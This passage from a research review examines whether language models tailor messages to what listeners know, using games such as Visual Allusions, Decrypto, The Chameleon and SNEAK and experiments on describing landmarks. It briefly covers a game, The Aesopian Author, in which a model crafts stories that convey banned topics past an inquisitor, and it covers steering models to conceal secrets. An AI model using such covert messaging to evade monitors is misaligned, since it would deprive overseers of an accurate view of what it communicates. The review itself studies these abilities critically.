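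GPT-5's much lower score in the untold condition looks like better evidence that beliefs about the other player matter, but other differences between the prompts could also explain it. The told prompt recommended using the stories, both for writing clues and for understanding the partner's. The untold prompt left out this advice and added that the stories were "relatively niche" and that the other players might not know them. GPT-5 may have taken this as a warning against allusions and avoided the stories for that reason, regardless of what it believed about Gemini-2.5-Pro.

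The experiment therefore does not meet Keysar's standard. A cleaner test would give both groups the same advice and vary only the sentence about who else has the stories.

To count the clues that referred to a story, the researchers changed the prompt to ask models to name any stories they had used in the clue. This request may have reminded the models to use one. The count also depends on what the models reported about their own clues.

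### Could the models have worked it out?

GPT-5 had good evidence that Gemini-2.5-Pro knew the stories, because five out of six of Gemini-2.5-Pro's clues referred to one. If these games had four players, as most did, each of the other players had been the storyteller once in the three rounds before GPT-5's turn. GPT-5 would therefore usually have had in memory a recent clue that drew on a story in its own prompt.

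Gemini-2.5-Pro had less evidence, because GPT-5 alluded to the stories in only one clue out of five. Gemini-2.5-Pro could have noticed that GPT-5 understood its own allusions, but a good guesser might have found the cards without recognizing them. How much each model could learn depended on how the other played, so the untold condition wasn't equally difficult for both.

Ahuja and colleagues connect the result to Lewis's distinction between having reasons to believe something and believing it. The clues and votes may have given the models reasons to believe that they shared the stories without leading them to that conclusion. Models making decisions in groups can similarly fail to detect that group members have unequal information. The researchers suggest testing whether more computation for reasoning would lead models to conclude that they share the stories.

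The evidence that neither model drew this conclusion comes mainly from the reasoning the models wrote before answering. The researchers could see only a summary of GPT-5's reasoning, and they acknowledge that even a full record may not faithfully reflect how a model reached its answer. The high awareness figures in the told condition show that the measure can detect awareness when a model mentions it. But a model that has just been told who its partner is can simply repeat the prompt, while one that is only beginning to suspect something might write nothing about it.

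The case is stronger for GPT-5, because it also acted as though it didn't expect anyone to recognise the stories. Gemini-2.5-Pro used them either way, so we can't infer its beliefs from its behaviour. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) studies games with hidden information, such as an opponent's card, and estimates a model's beliefs from its internal activity as well as its answers to questions. The same method might help researchers look for a belief that another player has the stories, even when the model never mentions it.

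Players can also succeed in Visual Allusions without common ground. The two prisoners needed to know a good deal about each other's knowledge before either could safely press the button, but an allusion works if Sam has read the story and recognises it in the clue. He loses nothing by guessing that Ruth meant it, even if he doesn't know whether she knows that he has read it. A good score therefore doesn't show that the players represented more than the first level or two of each other's knowledge.

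### Attuned and The Aesopian Author

Like the game with the "early winter" clue, Attuned takes its rules from the board game Wavelength. Two teams compete, each made up of two copies of one model. Each team has its own ten stories, and the prompt suggests using them to help one's teammate and confuse the other team. The sender sees a scale, such as "Ephemeral" to "Permanent", and a target between 0 and 100. It gives a clue, and then its teammate and the opposing team guess the target. The sender's goal is for its teammate to guess closer than the opposing team, so a clue that confuses everyone doesn't help.

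Senders succeeded about a third of the time, from 29% for Gemini-2.5-Pro to 37% for Claude Haiku 4.5. To succeed, the sender's team had to guess closer to the target than the other team and, in the detailed definition that Ahuja and colleagues give, also within 12.5 points of it. Because of this second requirement, a success rate below one half does not show that the models did worse than chance. One half is how often each of two equally good teams would be closer if there were no ties.

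Suppose at least one team gets that close in two rounds out of three, and each team is equally likely to be the closer one. The sender's team would then succeed in one third of rounds, even though sharing the stories gave it no advantage. Ties could lower this rate, because models that favour round numbers may often make the same guess, and the published rules don't cover ties. A rate of one third is therefore compatible with the stories having no effect, but doesn't prove it.

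The researchers could settle this by reporting how often the opposing team came closer and within the same distance, or by running the game without stories. They observed that senders usually connected a clue to a story but misjudged where their teammate would place it on the scale. That would be a failure to predict the teammate rather than to use the stories. GPT-5-mini won the most games, 66% of the 35 it played, but with a success rate of 34% it was hardly better than the others at getting clues across to its teammate. Its wins may have come from good guessing.

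In The Aesopian Author, a model plays an author who writes up to ten stories for an inquisitor and a critic. The inquisitor knows the author's official profile and keeps a record of its own past verdicts. The critic has all the author's earlier stories but not the profile. The author succeeds when the critic reads a story as about a banned topic and the inquisitor does not. GPT-5 succeeded an average of 2.2 times, Claude Sonnet 4.5 1.3 times, Gemini-2.5-Flash 1.2 times and Gemini-2.5-Pro 0.85 times, compared with 0.4 times for a control author that only praised the approved topic.

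### Human players and newer models

Ahuja and colleagues point out that they explicitly prompted each player to aim for only some of the listeners. They therefore don't know whether a model would use an allusion if it had to infer from the situation that it should. They also had no human players for comparison.

Kommers and colleagues have since made a partial comparison, without private stories. They took 350 rounds of Dixit that people had played online and had six open-weight models write clues for the same cards. For a card showing a woman in a long cloak in the snow, a human storyteller wrote "Let it go", after the song from the film *Frozen*, and three of the four listeners identified the card. GLM-4.6V-Flash wrote "A woman in a long blue cloak".

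Two other models rated all the clues, after the researchers checked their ratings against those of five human judges on a smaller set. Of the human clues, 43% required some cultural knowledge to understand, but only 3.9% of the models' clues did. When the models received only the rules and a length limit, the raters judged 28% to 93% of their clues too specific, depending on the model, compared with 2% of the human clues.

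A second prompt asked the models to consider how the other players would interpret the clue and to prefer figurative language. It made their clues less specific, and raters judged 98% of Gemma-3-27B's clues neither too specific nor too vague, compared with 97% of human clues. But the models still hardly ever used cultural references. Gemma-3-27B could evidently give clues of about the right difficulty without relying on anything that some listeners know and others don't. It also gave the fewest obvious clues of any model in the Visual Allusions tournament, so a model may do well there without taking much account of what listeners know.

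The human storyteller who wrote "Let it go" was in something like the untold condition. Unless the players knew each other, nobody had told her who had seen *Frozen*, but she could count on enough people knowing the song. Clark and Marshall trace this kind of common ground to membership of a community. By contrast, GPT-5 rarely used its stories unless it was told that someone shared them. The comparison isn't quite fair, since GPT-5's prompt described the stories as obscure, while almost everyone has heard of *Frozen*.

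The models may also be able to make cultural references but not do so by default. In the told condition of Visual Allusions, where the prompt supplied stories and suggested using them, GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro referred to a story in more than 90% of their clues. Kommers and colleagues tested much smaller models, switched off extended reasoning where a model had it, and told the models nothing about the other players' backgrounds. The human storytellers had also chosen their own cards, often with a clue already in mind, whereas the models had to write about a card that someone else had picked. Kommers and colleagues expect larger models to handle the basic task, and propose making it harder by adding more cards or describing what the other players have in common.

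Newer models have replaced all the leading ones that Ahuja and colleagues tested, and the researchers say the newer ones should be tested too. Nobody appears to have repeated the games with private stories since, with either newer models or people.

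## Games with a shared secret and an outsider

A model playing Visual Allusions had to search ten stories for something that suited a picture, and then avoid describing the picture. Simpler games replace the stories with one or a few secret words that the outsider doesn't know. The speaker has little to search through, so its failures are more likely to come from misjudging what one of its listeners could work out.

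### One turn of Decrypto

The formula for Ruth, Sam and Lily comes from Decrypto, which Lupu and colleagues adapted from a board game. Ruth and Sam share four numbered keywords for the whole game, for example star (1), jazz (2), thunder (3) and plane (4). On each turn, Ruth alone sees a code of three different digits. If the code is 2-3-4, she has to hint at jazz, thunder and plane in that order, so she might say "bass", "Zeus" and "takeoff". Sam finds the code by matching the hints to the keywords. Lily hears the same hints but doesn't know the keywords, so on the first turn she can only guess at random among the 24 possible codes.

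After Sam and Lily have both guessed, everyone learns the code. Lily now knows that "Zeus" belongs to digit 3, and if Ruth says "lightning" on a later turn, Lily can guess 3 without identifying the keyword. Ruth and Sam lose once Sam has guessed wrong twice or Lily has guessed right twice. They win if they survive eight turns.

Every hint becomes common ground for all three players, so Ruth has to keep finding new ways to hint at the same words. For the code 4-1-3, Lupu and colleagues suggest "two", "clone" and "AC/DC". A geometric plane has two dimensions, programmers can both "clone" and "star" a project on GitHub, and AC/DC recorded the song "Thunderstruck". Lily could hardly connect these hints with the earlier ones, but Sam needs to know some geometry, programming and rock music to understand them.

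The models' hints were usually much more literal. After using "steed", "charger" and "mount" for the keyword "horse", one of the smaller models, Llama 3.1-8B, chose "beast". When models played all three roles, Lily won the great majority of games. Different instructions would probably have made little difference, since Lupu and colleagues tried 625 combinations of prompts with two Llama models and found that the choice of model affected game length more than the wording did.

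### Partners who associate words in the same way

The researchers compared the models with much simpler programs that use word embeddings. An embedding gives each word a list of numbers, learned from text, so that words used in similar contexts get similar lists. The program playing Ruth takes the K nouns closest to a keyword, discards any that are closer to another keyword, and picks one of the rest at random. The program playing Sam matches each hint to the closest keyword. If both use the same embedding, Sam always picks the right keyword, because Ruth has already discarded any hint that he would match to a different one.

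K controls how remote the hints are. As K grows, Lily finds the hints harder to connect, and two programs with the same embedding become very hard to beat. Two programs with different embeddings, GloVe and Word2Vec, do well enough while K is small, but they misinterpret each other's hints in most games once K exceeds 128. For example, "oil" is the 50th closest noun to "fire" in GloVe but is not among the closest thousand in Word2Vec.

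With K at 16, the embedding programs did better together than any team of language models, but they communicated badly with language-model partners. The programs do not model what Lily might guess. They make their hints hard for her to interpret by choosing at random among fairly remote associations, and they can decode each other's hints because they associate words in the same way. A team can therefore score well in Decrypto without theory of mind if the partners are similar enough.

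Two copies of one language model should have this kind of similarity, which could explain some of the allies' success in Visual Allusions. But Lupu and colleagues found no advantage from pairing a model with its own copy. How often a pair miscommunicated depended mostly on which model was guessing. In one game between copies of Llama 3.1-8B, the keywords were "mother", "cell", "fort" and "device". The speaker gave "biology" as a hint for "cell", and its copy guessed "mother".

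This evidence may not carry over to Visual Allusions. Among the embedding programs, similarity mattered most when the hints were remote, but the language models mostly gave obvious hints, which any competent partner could follow. Copies might still have an advantage when they allude to something obscure. Also, two of the four language models in the main matches were Llama models, so some of the mixed pairs were closely related.

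### Ten human games, replayed

Lupu and colleagues also recorded ten games in which people played Ruth and Sam against Llama 3.1-70B as Lily. The human teams won four. The researchers then replayed the games with the same human hints but with a different model as Lily or Sam.

As Lily, the best models were DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. Against either, the human teams would have won only two games out of ten. As Sam, every model did worse than the humans. Two errors end a game, so a team can make at most 20 errors in ten games. The human guessers made 11, Claude 3.7 Sonnet about 13, GPT-4o about 17 and DeepSeek-R1 about 19, while both embedding programs made all 20. The embedding programs never won with a human partner, although they had beaten the language models when they played together.

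The replays put the models at some disadvantage. After each turn, the person giving the hints saw how the human partner had interpreted them and could adapt the next hints to that partner. A model playing Sam has to follow hints meant for someone else, much like the overhearers who understood less than the participants. Ten games is also a very small sample. Even so, the models differed a good deal on identical hints, and the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and people was fairly small.

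### Predicting what the outsider will guess

In another test, the model playing Ruth gave its hints and then had to predict which code Lily would guess. Lily found the right code on about 52% of turns. Every model except Llama 3.1-70B predicted on nearly every turn that she would find it, even on the first turn, when she can only guess. Lupu and colleagues call this a double failure because the models' predictions seemed to ignore that Lily lacked the keywords, and if the models did expect her to find the code, they should have given different hints.

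But the prediction rate alone doesn't establish either failure. The models had to name a single code, and if Lily guesses the right one about half the time, she is unlikely to guess any other code as often. A speaker who understood Lily's position perfectly could therefore predict the right code on most turns because it was the best bet. On the first turn, all 24 codes are equally likely, so the right one is as good a prediction as any other. Llama 3.1-70B, the one model that often predicted a wrong guess, was less accurate than the others at predicting what Lily would say. Asking the models for the probability that Lily would find the code would have been a better test.

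The models' writing before they answered is more convincing. In a game with the keywords "hill", "library", "material" and "marriage", Claude 3.7 Sonnet began by listing what Lily knew, with the four keywords at the top. The researchers then added a reminder to the prompt that Lily did not know the keywords or even the set they came from. In the published example, OpenAI's o1 repeated this correctly and reasoned that "mound" might make her think of a hill. It then described her turning hill, marriage and material into the right digits "in some consistent numbering system", though on the first turn she could not have known which digit went with which word.

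Most models did much better on another test in the same study. A model playing Lily guessed the four keywords from the hints so far. In a separate prompt, it learned the real keywords and had to say what a second eavesdropper would have thought they were before the reveal. This directly tests the curse of knowledge, and most models avoided giving the real keywords as their answer. No model matched its own earlier guess more than 10% of the time, but the models couldn't see that guess, and a match required all four words exactly. So these models could usually recognise that someone lacked the keywords when asked about the keywords themselves, but they lost track of this when they had to work out what that person would do.

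Lupu and colleagues suspect that training on problems with checkable answers has taught reasoning models to always give a definite answer, but they have not tested this.

All these models date from 2024 and early 2025, and nobody seems to have published results for newer ones. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a survey from October 2026, still relies on the original findings. It also says that reasoning models did worse at the game than older models, but they did worse only on the questions about what players know. In the replays of human games, a reasoning model did best in both roles.

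### The Chameleon

In Decrypto, Ruth knows which listener shares her keywords, but in The Chameleon, another board game, she has to find out who shares the secret. All the players see a list of possible secret words, and all but one, the chameleon, know which word is the secret. The chameleon pretends to know. Each player in turn says one word related to the secret, and then everyone votes on who the chameleon is. If they choose correctly, the chameleon gets one chance to guess the secret word. The others win only if they find the chameleon and the chameleon then guesses wrong.

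A clue has to show the informed players that the speaker knows the secret word without revealing it to the chameleon. In a sample game from *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, the list had sixteen historical periods, and the clues included "factory", "steam" and "coal". The secret was the Industrial Revolution, which anyone could have guessed from "factory" alone. "Europe" would also have fit the Renaissance, the Victorian era and several other periods, but the chameleon could easily have said it too.

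Karabag, Sobotka and Topcu (2025), in *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?*, had six language models play 100 games each, with four players and sixteen possible secret words. They compared the results with a strategy in which the informed players say nothing useful about the word and always vote for the first player. With this strategy, the informed players find the chameleon, the player who doesn't know the word, a quarter of the time. The chameleon then guesses the word wrong 15 times out of 16, so the informed players win about 23% of games.

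In this table, the chameleon is always an ordinary copy of the same model as the other players.

| Informed players | Find the chameleon | Chameleon then guesses the word | Informed players win |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 64% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57% | 92% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 44% | 86% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, told to be cryptic | 22% | 68% | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, steered | 21% | 48% | 11% |
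| Qwen3 32B | 38% | 71% | 11% |
| Qwen3 32B, told to be cryptic | 40% | 68% | 13% |
| Qwen3 32B, steered | 41% | 56% | 18% |

GPT-5 was the best at finding the chameleon but lost every game. It may give revealing clues, or it may be very good at guessing the word from them. When GPT-5 was always the chameleon, no model playing as the informed players won more than 6% of games. After being caught, GPT-5 guessed the word 100% of the time against its own copies and 82% of the time against Llama players, so its clues were apparently at least as revealing as Llama's.

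The first clue revealed the most about the secret. When GPT-4.1 guessed the secret from the first informed player's clue alone, it was right about 85% of the time, and the remaining clues raised this only to about 95%. Its accuracy dropped considerably when it saw a later player's clue instead. Karabag and colleagues suggest that later players may notice that the group has already revealed too much and hold back. A simpler possibility is that the first player had already used the most obvious word.

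Telling Llama to be as cryptic as possible made its clues harder for the chameleon to use, but it also made them harder for the other informed players to understand, and the informed players found the chameleon only half as often. The researchers also tried steering the model, or changing its internal activity directly while it runs. They recorded this activity while the model followed instructions to reveal little, and again when it was told to reveal a lot. They then added a multiple of the difference to the model's activity during ordinary games. Steering concealed the secret better than instructions did, and for Qwen it did so without making the chameleon harder to find. Qwen's best result, 18%, was still no better than ignoring the secret, though 100 games are too few to tell the two apart.

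Karabag and colleagues conclude that the models have some grasp of how to conceal information but underestimate what others can infer. Without special instructions, Llama's internal activity resembled its activity when told to reveal a moderate amount of information. This fits their explanation, but the comparison uses only Llama's own responses to instructions and doesn't measure what Llama predicted the chameleon would guess.

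They also prove that informed players can do better than 23% if they agree on a method beforehand, even if the chameleon knows the method. With four players and fifteen possible words, the first player names twelve words that include the secret, the second names nine of those twelve, the third six of the nine, and the last three of the six. The chameleon has to remove words without knowing the secret, and anyone who removes the secret is exposed. If no one is exposed, the others vote for the first player. By the researchers' formula, the informed players win at least a third of games this way. Language models could not be expected to use this method without agreeing on it first, but it shows how players can test each other's knowledge while revealing little of their own.

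### Tracking who the outsider is

The informed players in The Chameleon can adapt their clues only if they have some idea who is who. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* examines what three open-weight models had inferred during these games. The researchers trained a probe, a simple statistical model, to read the chameleon's identity from a language model's internal activity, then compared its accuracy with that of the language model's own answer. The probe was more accurate, so the language models held information about the chameleon's identity that they did not report when asked.

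For the secret word, by contrast, the models' answers were better than the estimate from their internal activity. The researchers attribute this to having to compare the model's activity with its representations of the candidate words, a much cruder method than training a probe.

They also tested whether the models updated their estimates of who the chameleon was correctly after each clue. They measured how much more likely the model itself would be to say the clue word if one player were the chameleon than if another were, then used Bayes' rule to calculate how much its estimates should shift. The actual shifts agreed with these calculations at first, but by the third turn the correlation had fallen to less than half its initial value. When the researchers added the probe's estimates to the prompt, the models played differently but did not consistently do better. Steering the models towards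 different secret words had no more effect than chance, which the researchers again attribute to the cruder technique.

So a model can contain fairly good information about who lacks the secret and still make little use of it. These experiments don't show whether models also contain but underuse information about what the chameleon could infer from a clue, which is what the informed players most need to predict.

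### SNEAK and its scores

The outcome of a full game of The Chameleon depends on the quality of the votes and guesses as well as the clues. *SNEAK* (Avsian and Heck, 2026) reduces the game to one message that can be scored directly. The speaker sees a category, a list of up to twelve words and the secret word, and writes a message of one to five words. Other language models then act as the two listeners.

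The ally knows the secret word. It sees the message among five decoys and has to pick the one that came from somebody who knew the secret. The outsider sees only the message and the word list, and has to guess the secret. Both listeners give a probability for each option, and the scores adjust these for the chance of guessing correctly at random:

Utility = (ally's probability − 1/6) / (1 − 1/6)

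Leakage = (outsider's probability − 1/12) / (1 − 1/12)

SoftScore = utility × (1 − leakage)

Negative results count as zero. If the ally assigns a probability of 0.9 to the right message and the outsider assigns 0.4 to the secret word, utility is 0.88, leakage is about 0.345, and the SoftScore is 0.88 × 0.655, or about 0.58. Avsian and Heck multiply all scores by 100. Their example of a good message is "rabbit" for "hat", which suggests a magician to anyone already thinking of a hat. For "dog", the message "fetch" has full utility but leaks almost everything.

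They ran the test on 1,394 secret words from 117 categories. The table shows some of the results, including three simple strategies for comparison.

| Source of the message | Utility | Leakage | SoftScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (best of three) | 91.3 | 33.8 | 59.2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 92.2 | 59.2 | 34.9 |
| Synonym for the category | 31.5 | 7.6 | 28.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.4 | 69.2 | 22.2 |
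| GPT-5.4 | 63.5 | 49.9 | 21.0 |
| Synonym for the secret word | 75.7 | 71.0 | 12.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15.3 | 11.9 | 9.5 |
| Random word | 7.9 | 7.9 | 6.7 |

Claude Opus 4.6 leaked almost as much to the outsider as a synonym for the secret word would have. People helped the ally about as much as the better models did and leaked far less. Gemma-3-27B did best among the models, although it is much smaller than Claude or GPT-5.4. It was also the best model at avoiding obvious clues in Visual Allusions.

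### How far people are really ahead

The comparison with people is less fair than it looks, because the two groups had different instructions. Avsian and Heck told the models to think about what uniquely characterises the word and to write a message that "should strongly hint at the secret word" and help distinguish it from the other candidates. They told people to make the word hard for someone without the secret to guess confidently, and to avoid naming its most distinctive feature. A model that followed its instructions would therefore leak a lot. This may partly explain the weak results of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but the researchers report no run in which models received the instructions given to people.

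The human score is also the best of three attempts, whereas each model had one. Three people wrote a message for each of 117 secret words, and only the highest-scoring message counted. A stricter measure helps to estimate how much this matters. It counts a message as a success if the ally ranks the secret word first and the outsider does not. By this measure, the best human messages succeeded 54.7% of the time. If each person had the same independent chance p of success, then 1 − (1 − p)³ = 0.547, and p is about 23%. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 21% of the time and Gemma-3-27B 34%.

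A typical person probably did better than 23%. Some secret words are harder than others for everyone, so three attempts at the same word add less than independent attempts would. But the published figures don't rule out that one person, on average, did no better than Gemma. Reporting the average of the three human scores would settle this.

### What the listeners and decoys measure

The listeners were three older open-weight models, Mixtral-8x7B, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B. All three ranked the speakers in much the same order. Avsian and Heck also had five people do each listener's task for 117 messages. The models' choice matched the most common human choice on 89% of the ally's items but only 67% of the outsider's, so the leakage score has less support from human judgments. A stronger outsider might also decode messages that these models could not, which would lower every speaker's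 score.

Utility has a different weakness, which is that the ally already knows the secret and so, unlike Sam in Decrypto, has nothing to recover from the message. The researchers chose the decoys by taking the most frequent terms related to each word on the list in WordNet, a database of words and their meanings. These decoys tend to fit the whole category rather than the secret word, so they are fairly easy to rule out. For "cocktail", one message was "combination" and the decoys were "drink", "beverage", "alcohol", "potable" and "drinkable". The ally only has to notice which message fits a cocktail better than drinks in general.

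A synonym for the category scored higher than Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, although it contains no information about the secret. But when the researchers replaced the decoys with ones from a language model, the synonym's SoftScore fell from 28.4 to 14.5, while GPT-5.4's fell only from 21.0 to 20.5.

GPT-5.4's leakage, however, rose from 49.9 to 68.9 between the two sets of results. Decoys cannot have caused this, because the outsider never sees them. The two sets probably contain different messages from GPT-5.4 or treat failed messages differently. The higher figure is consistent with GPT-5.4's leakage of about 68 in its other runs, so it probably belongs with Claude Opus 4.6 among the models that leak too much.

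Gemini 3.1 Pro scored low because its messages were little more use to the ally than a random word. A synonym for the secret word also scores low, but because the outsider understands it. Gemini's messages may have been too obscure for these listeners, or something may have gone wrong in collecting them; the scores alone don't show which. In either case, its SoftScore of 9.5 is not evidence that it reveals secrets, and comparisons between models need utility and leakage as well as SoftScore.

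### More reasoning and a second draft

Asking models for some reasoning before the message made little difference to the balance between utility and leakage. GPT-5.4's utility rose from 63 to 84, but its leakage rose from 50 to 68, and its SoftScore increased by less than one point. Qwen3-235B's SoftScore rose by about one point, and only Gemma-3-27B's improved noticeably, from 34.9 to 39.2. Having a model write several messages, check them and choose the best did not help much either.

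A second draft worked better for the two open-weight models. The model writes a message for the secret word, then writes another using the first as its starting point, and each step moves further from the secret. Gemma's leakage fell from 59 to 26 and its utility from 92 to 63, but its SoftScore rose to 40.8. Qwen3's SoftScore rose from 25.6 to 33.6. GPT-5.4's second draft leaked as much as its other attempts, and its SoftScore stayed about the same, at 22.6.

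The second draft is more indirect whoever the listeners are, much like an embedding program's hints at a higher value of K. Gemma could therefore improve without estimating what the outsider would guess, but the ally also recognised these more indirect messages less often. A speaker who could predict both listeners would look for the few associations, such as the rabbit in the hat, that help the ally much more than the outsider.

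## Describing things to listeners who know more or less

In Decrypto, The Chameleon and SNEAK, speakers try to keep somebody from understanding. Most speakers have no one to exclude and only need to say enough for their listener to understand. Isaacs and Clark (1987) studied how people do this when discussing pictures of New York City. New Yorkers used names such as "Citicorp Building" with listeners who knew the city, and longer descriptions such as "the building with the slanted roof" with those who didn't.

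A name is short and exact, but useless to a listener who has never learned it. A speaker's choice between a name and a description is therefore evidence of what the speaker thinks the listener knows.

### Names learned together and names learned apart

In *Memory Representations Supporting Speakers' Choice of Referring Expression*, Gorman, Gegg-Harrison and colleagues (2011) taught pairs of acquaintances invented names, such as "Grampent" and "Molget", for cartoon monsters and robots. Each pair learned twelve names together. One person, the director, then learned twelve more while the partner played a computer game and listened to music on headphones. Afterwards, the director told the partner which of three creatures to click on. Directors often used a name by itself if both people had learned it, but rarely did so if only the director had.

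In a second experiment, the partners learned the shared names separately, and the director knew which ones the partner had learned. Directors used the shared names as often as before, but they also used more names that the partner had never heard. Some first asked whether the partner knew a name. When the experimenters later asked which names both people had learned, these directors were right 91% of the time, compared with 98% for those who had learned alongside their partner. Directors who had learned the shared names next to a third person scored in between. Gorman and colleagues conclude that the memory of learning something with a partner helps a speaker recall that the partner knows it.

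The directors who learned apart from their partners were told what their partners knew. A language model usually learns about its listener in a similar way, from a sentence in the prompt. But it can reread that sentence, so it may not share the directors' difficulty.

People may also judge what a listener knows by how much the two of them have in common overall. In an experiment by Wu and Keysar (2007), speakers used more names with partners who had learned 18 of the 24 names than with partners who had learned 6. But a later study of the same task found that when speakers used a name their partner hadn't learned, they usually added a description immediately, so they seem to have known that the name alone would not be enough.

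Information that only the speaker has still affects what they say. In *The Role of Common Ground in Audience Design*, Vanlangendonck, Willems and colleagues had speakers describe an object while only the speaker could see a second one of a different size. Speakers added an unnecessary size word on 18% of trials, compared with 11% when the hidden object was unrelated. In a harder version, the speaker saw three sizes and the listener only two, so the listener had to guess which object "medium" meant. Speakers used the word 9% of the time.

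### Eighty pictures and two kinds of user

Ryskin, Gawel and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Audience Design in LLMs*, adapted the New York experiment for GPT-4o, GPT-4-turbo and Gemini 1.5. They used 80 pictures, two each of 20 landmarks in New York and 20 in San Francisco. Each model described every picture three times for a user familiar with the city and three times for an unfamiliar one. The familiar user claimed to live and work in the city. The unfamiliar user claimed to live and work in "an isolated region outside the US" and never to have been abroad.

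The researchers also varied whether the user asked for a plain description, one that was easy to remember and retell, or one detailed enough to draw the scene from.

| Request | Model | Words, familiar user | Words, unfamiliar user | Proper nouns, familiar user | Proper nouns, unfamiliar user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe | GPT-4o | 75.4 | 87.9 | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| Describe | GPT-4-turbo | 125.9 | 164.8 | 4.0% | 2.0% |
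| Describe | Gemini 1.5 | 51.2 | 63.7 | 4.0% | 1.0% |
| Retell | GPT-4o | 94.3 | 109.8 | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Retell | GPT-4-turbo | 202.3 | 243.9 | 3.6% | 0.7% |
| Retell | Gemini 1.5 | 60.9 | 79.1 | 5.1% | 1.1% |
| Draw | GPT-4o | 159.0 | 161.0 | 1.9% | 1.0% |
| Draw | GPT-4-turbo | 284.0 | 295.0 | 2.5% | 1.5% |
| Draw | Gemini 1.5 | 120.0 | 123.0 | 1.7% | 0.8% |

For a plain description, all three models wrote more for the unfamiliar user and used proportionately fewer proper nouns. GPT-4o's descriptions were about 17% longer, and their proper nouns fell from roughly two per description to one. When the user wanted to retell the description, the number of proper nouns fell from about four to one in every three descriptions.

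When the user wanted to draw the scene, the difference in length almost disappeared, and only GPT-4-turbo's was larger than chance could easily explain. This makes sense, because someone drawing a building needs to know its shape and colour even if they know its name. Ryskin and colleagues suggest that the request reduced the pressure to be brief. The difference in the share of proper nouns also shrank, but mainly because the descriptions were much longer. GPT-4o still used about three proper nouns for the familiar user and one and a half for the unfamiliar one, a difference as large as in its plain descriptions.

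### What else differed between the users

Only the familiar user named the city, and a model that has just read "New York City" may be more likely to name a New York landmark, no matter who is asking. The unfamiliar user's introduction was also longer, at 17 words instead of 8, and models may write more in reply to longer messages. The introduction's length can't fully explain the difference in reply length, though, because the same introductions made almost no difference to it when the user wanted to draw.

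A model might also assume that someone from an isolated region needs simpler English, or an explanation of what a skyscraper is. Under Keysar's standard, the two users should differ only in what they know. One user could write "I know New York City very well" and the other "I have never visited New York City". Both sentences name the city and are about the same length.

In the monster experiments, the partner clicked on the right creature 99% of the time, so the directors' descriptions worked. Ryskin and colleagues measured how descriptions changed, but nobody had to use those descriptions, so the study didn't test whether the changes would have helped anyone.

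### Three turns about the same pictures

People also say less as they build up common ground with a partner. A speaker may first describe an abstract figure as someone dancing with their arms out, and two rounds later just say "the dancer". Ryskin and colleagues looked for this in GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo. A user sent the models a row of five pictures and asked what they were and how they were arranged, then sent the same pictures twice more in a new order.

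When the user was friendly and wrote shorter messages each time, the models' answers also became shorter. Between the first and second turns, GPT-4o's fell by about 40 words and GPT-4-turbo's by about 68. When the researchers kept the user's messages at a constant length, GPT-4o's second answer was no shorter than its first, and GPT-4-turbo's fell by only 34 words. With sixteen pictures and messages of constant length, GPT-4o's second answer was 34 words longer than its first. (For sixteen pictures and shrinking messages, the paper repeats the five-picture results to the last digit, which is probably a copying error.)

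Ryskin and colleagues take this as a sign that the models were mainly matching simple features of the user's messages, such as their length. But the content of the questions changed along with their length. In the version with shrinking messages, the second question was only about how the pictures were arranged, and the third was only about whether the arrangement had changed. In the longer messages, the user asked the model to explain how each arrangement compared with an earlier one. A model that just answered each question would have produced much the same pattern. Padding identical questions with irrelevant words would test whether length matters by itself.

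In every version, the models still wrote more for the unfamiliar user, so their response to what the user said about themselves didn't depend on the user's messages getting shorter.

### Newer models in longer games

The models in those experiments are now old, but several groups have since tested newer ones in longer games. Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, had pairs describe ten abstract figures to each other in five rounds. From the first round to the last, human pairs shortened their descriptions from 20 words to 6 and improved their accuracy from 81% to 93%. Pairs of GPT-5 models improved from 56% to 99% accuracy, but their descriptions shrank only from 58 words to 56.

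Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, used pictures of baskets, which are harder to name. In each of four rounds, one partner described twelve baskets in order, and the other had to put them in the same order. Pairs of GPT-5.2 models used about three times as many words as people in the first round and did not use fewer in later rounds, while their accuracy fell from 92% to 77%. Accuracy fell even faster when GPT-5.2 described the baskets to a person, partly because the model sometimes began describing them in the wrong order, which is a different failure from ignoring common ground. These results are for GPT-5.2 without extended reasoning. In a few trial sessions with reasoning switched on, accuracy held up better.

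Some of the same researchers then examined why the two studies disagreed about accuracy and brevity. In *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Paige and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 models one of two prompts. The first asked them to be concise but informative, while the second explicitly told them to shorten their descriptions over the rounds. With the first prompt, GPT-5.5 used about 710 words per round and GPT-5.2 about 1,250. The second prompt cut these totals by 76% and 63%, respectively. With it, GPT-5.5 soon used labels such as "tall cylinder" and "bunny red eye", and by the fifth round it was using fewer than three words per basket. It still placed 97.5% of the baskets correctly. The two prompts also differed in the output format and the reasoning they asked for, so the instruction to shorten may not account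 for the whole difference.

In the rational speech act model, a speaker who wants to be understood has little reason to shorten a description unless words take effort. Jones and colleagues point out that every word takes people effort, but language models have no built-in reason to be brief. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025) added such a reason by training a speaker on both the listener's success and the cost of its messages. Jones and colleagues report that the speaker then developed shared labels with human listeners. *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) found that training on examples from human conversations also helped, though the models never practised the game itself.

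A listener may not understand a short label. Jones and colleagues repeated their experiment with a prompt telling GPT-5 to keep its descriptions short and to compare the figures to familiar things, as people do. In pairs of one person and one model, messages became as short as those between people, but accuracy stayed well below that of human pairs. The researchers suspect that people and models see different things in the figures. If so, a label that one copy of GPT-5 would recognise might mean little to a person.

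### Would the same words do for any partner?

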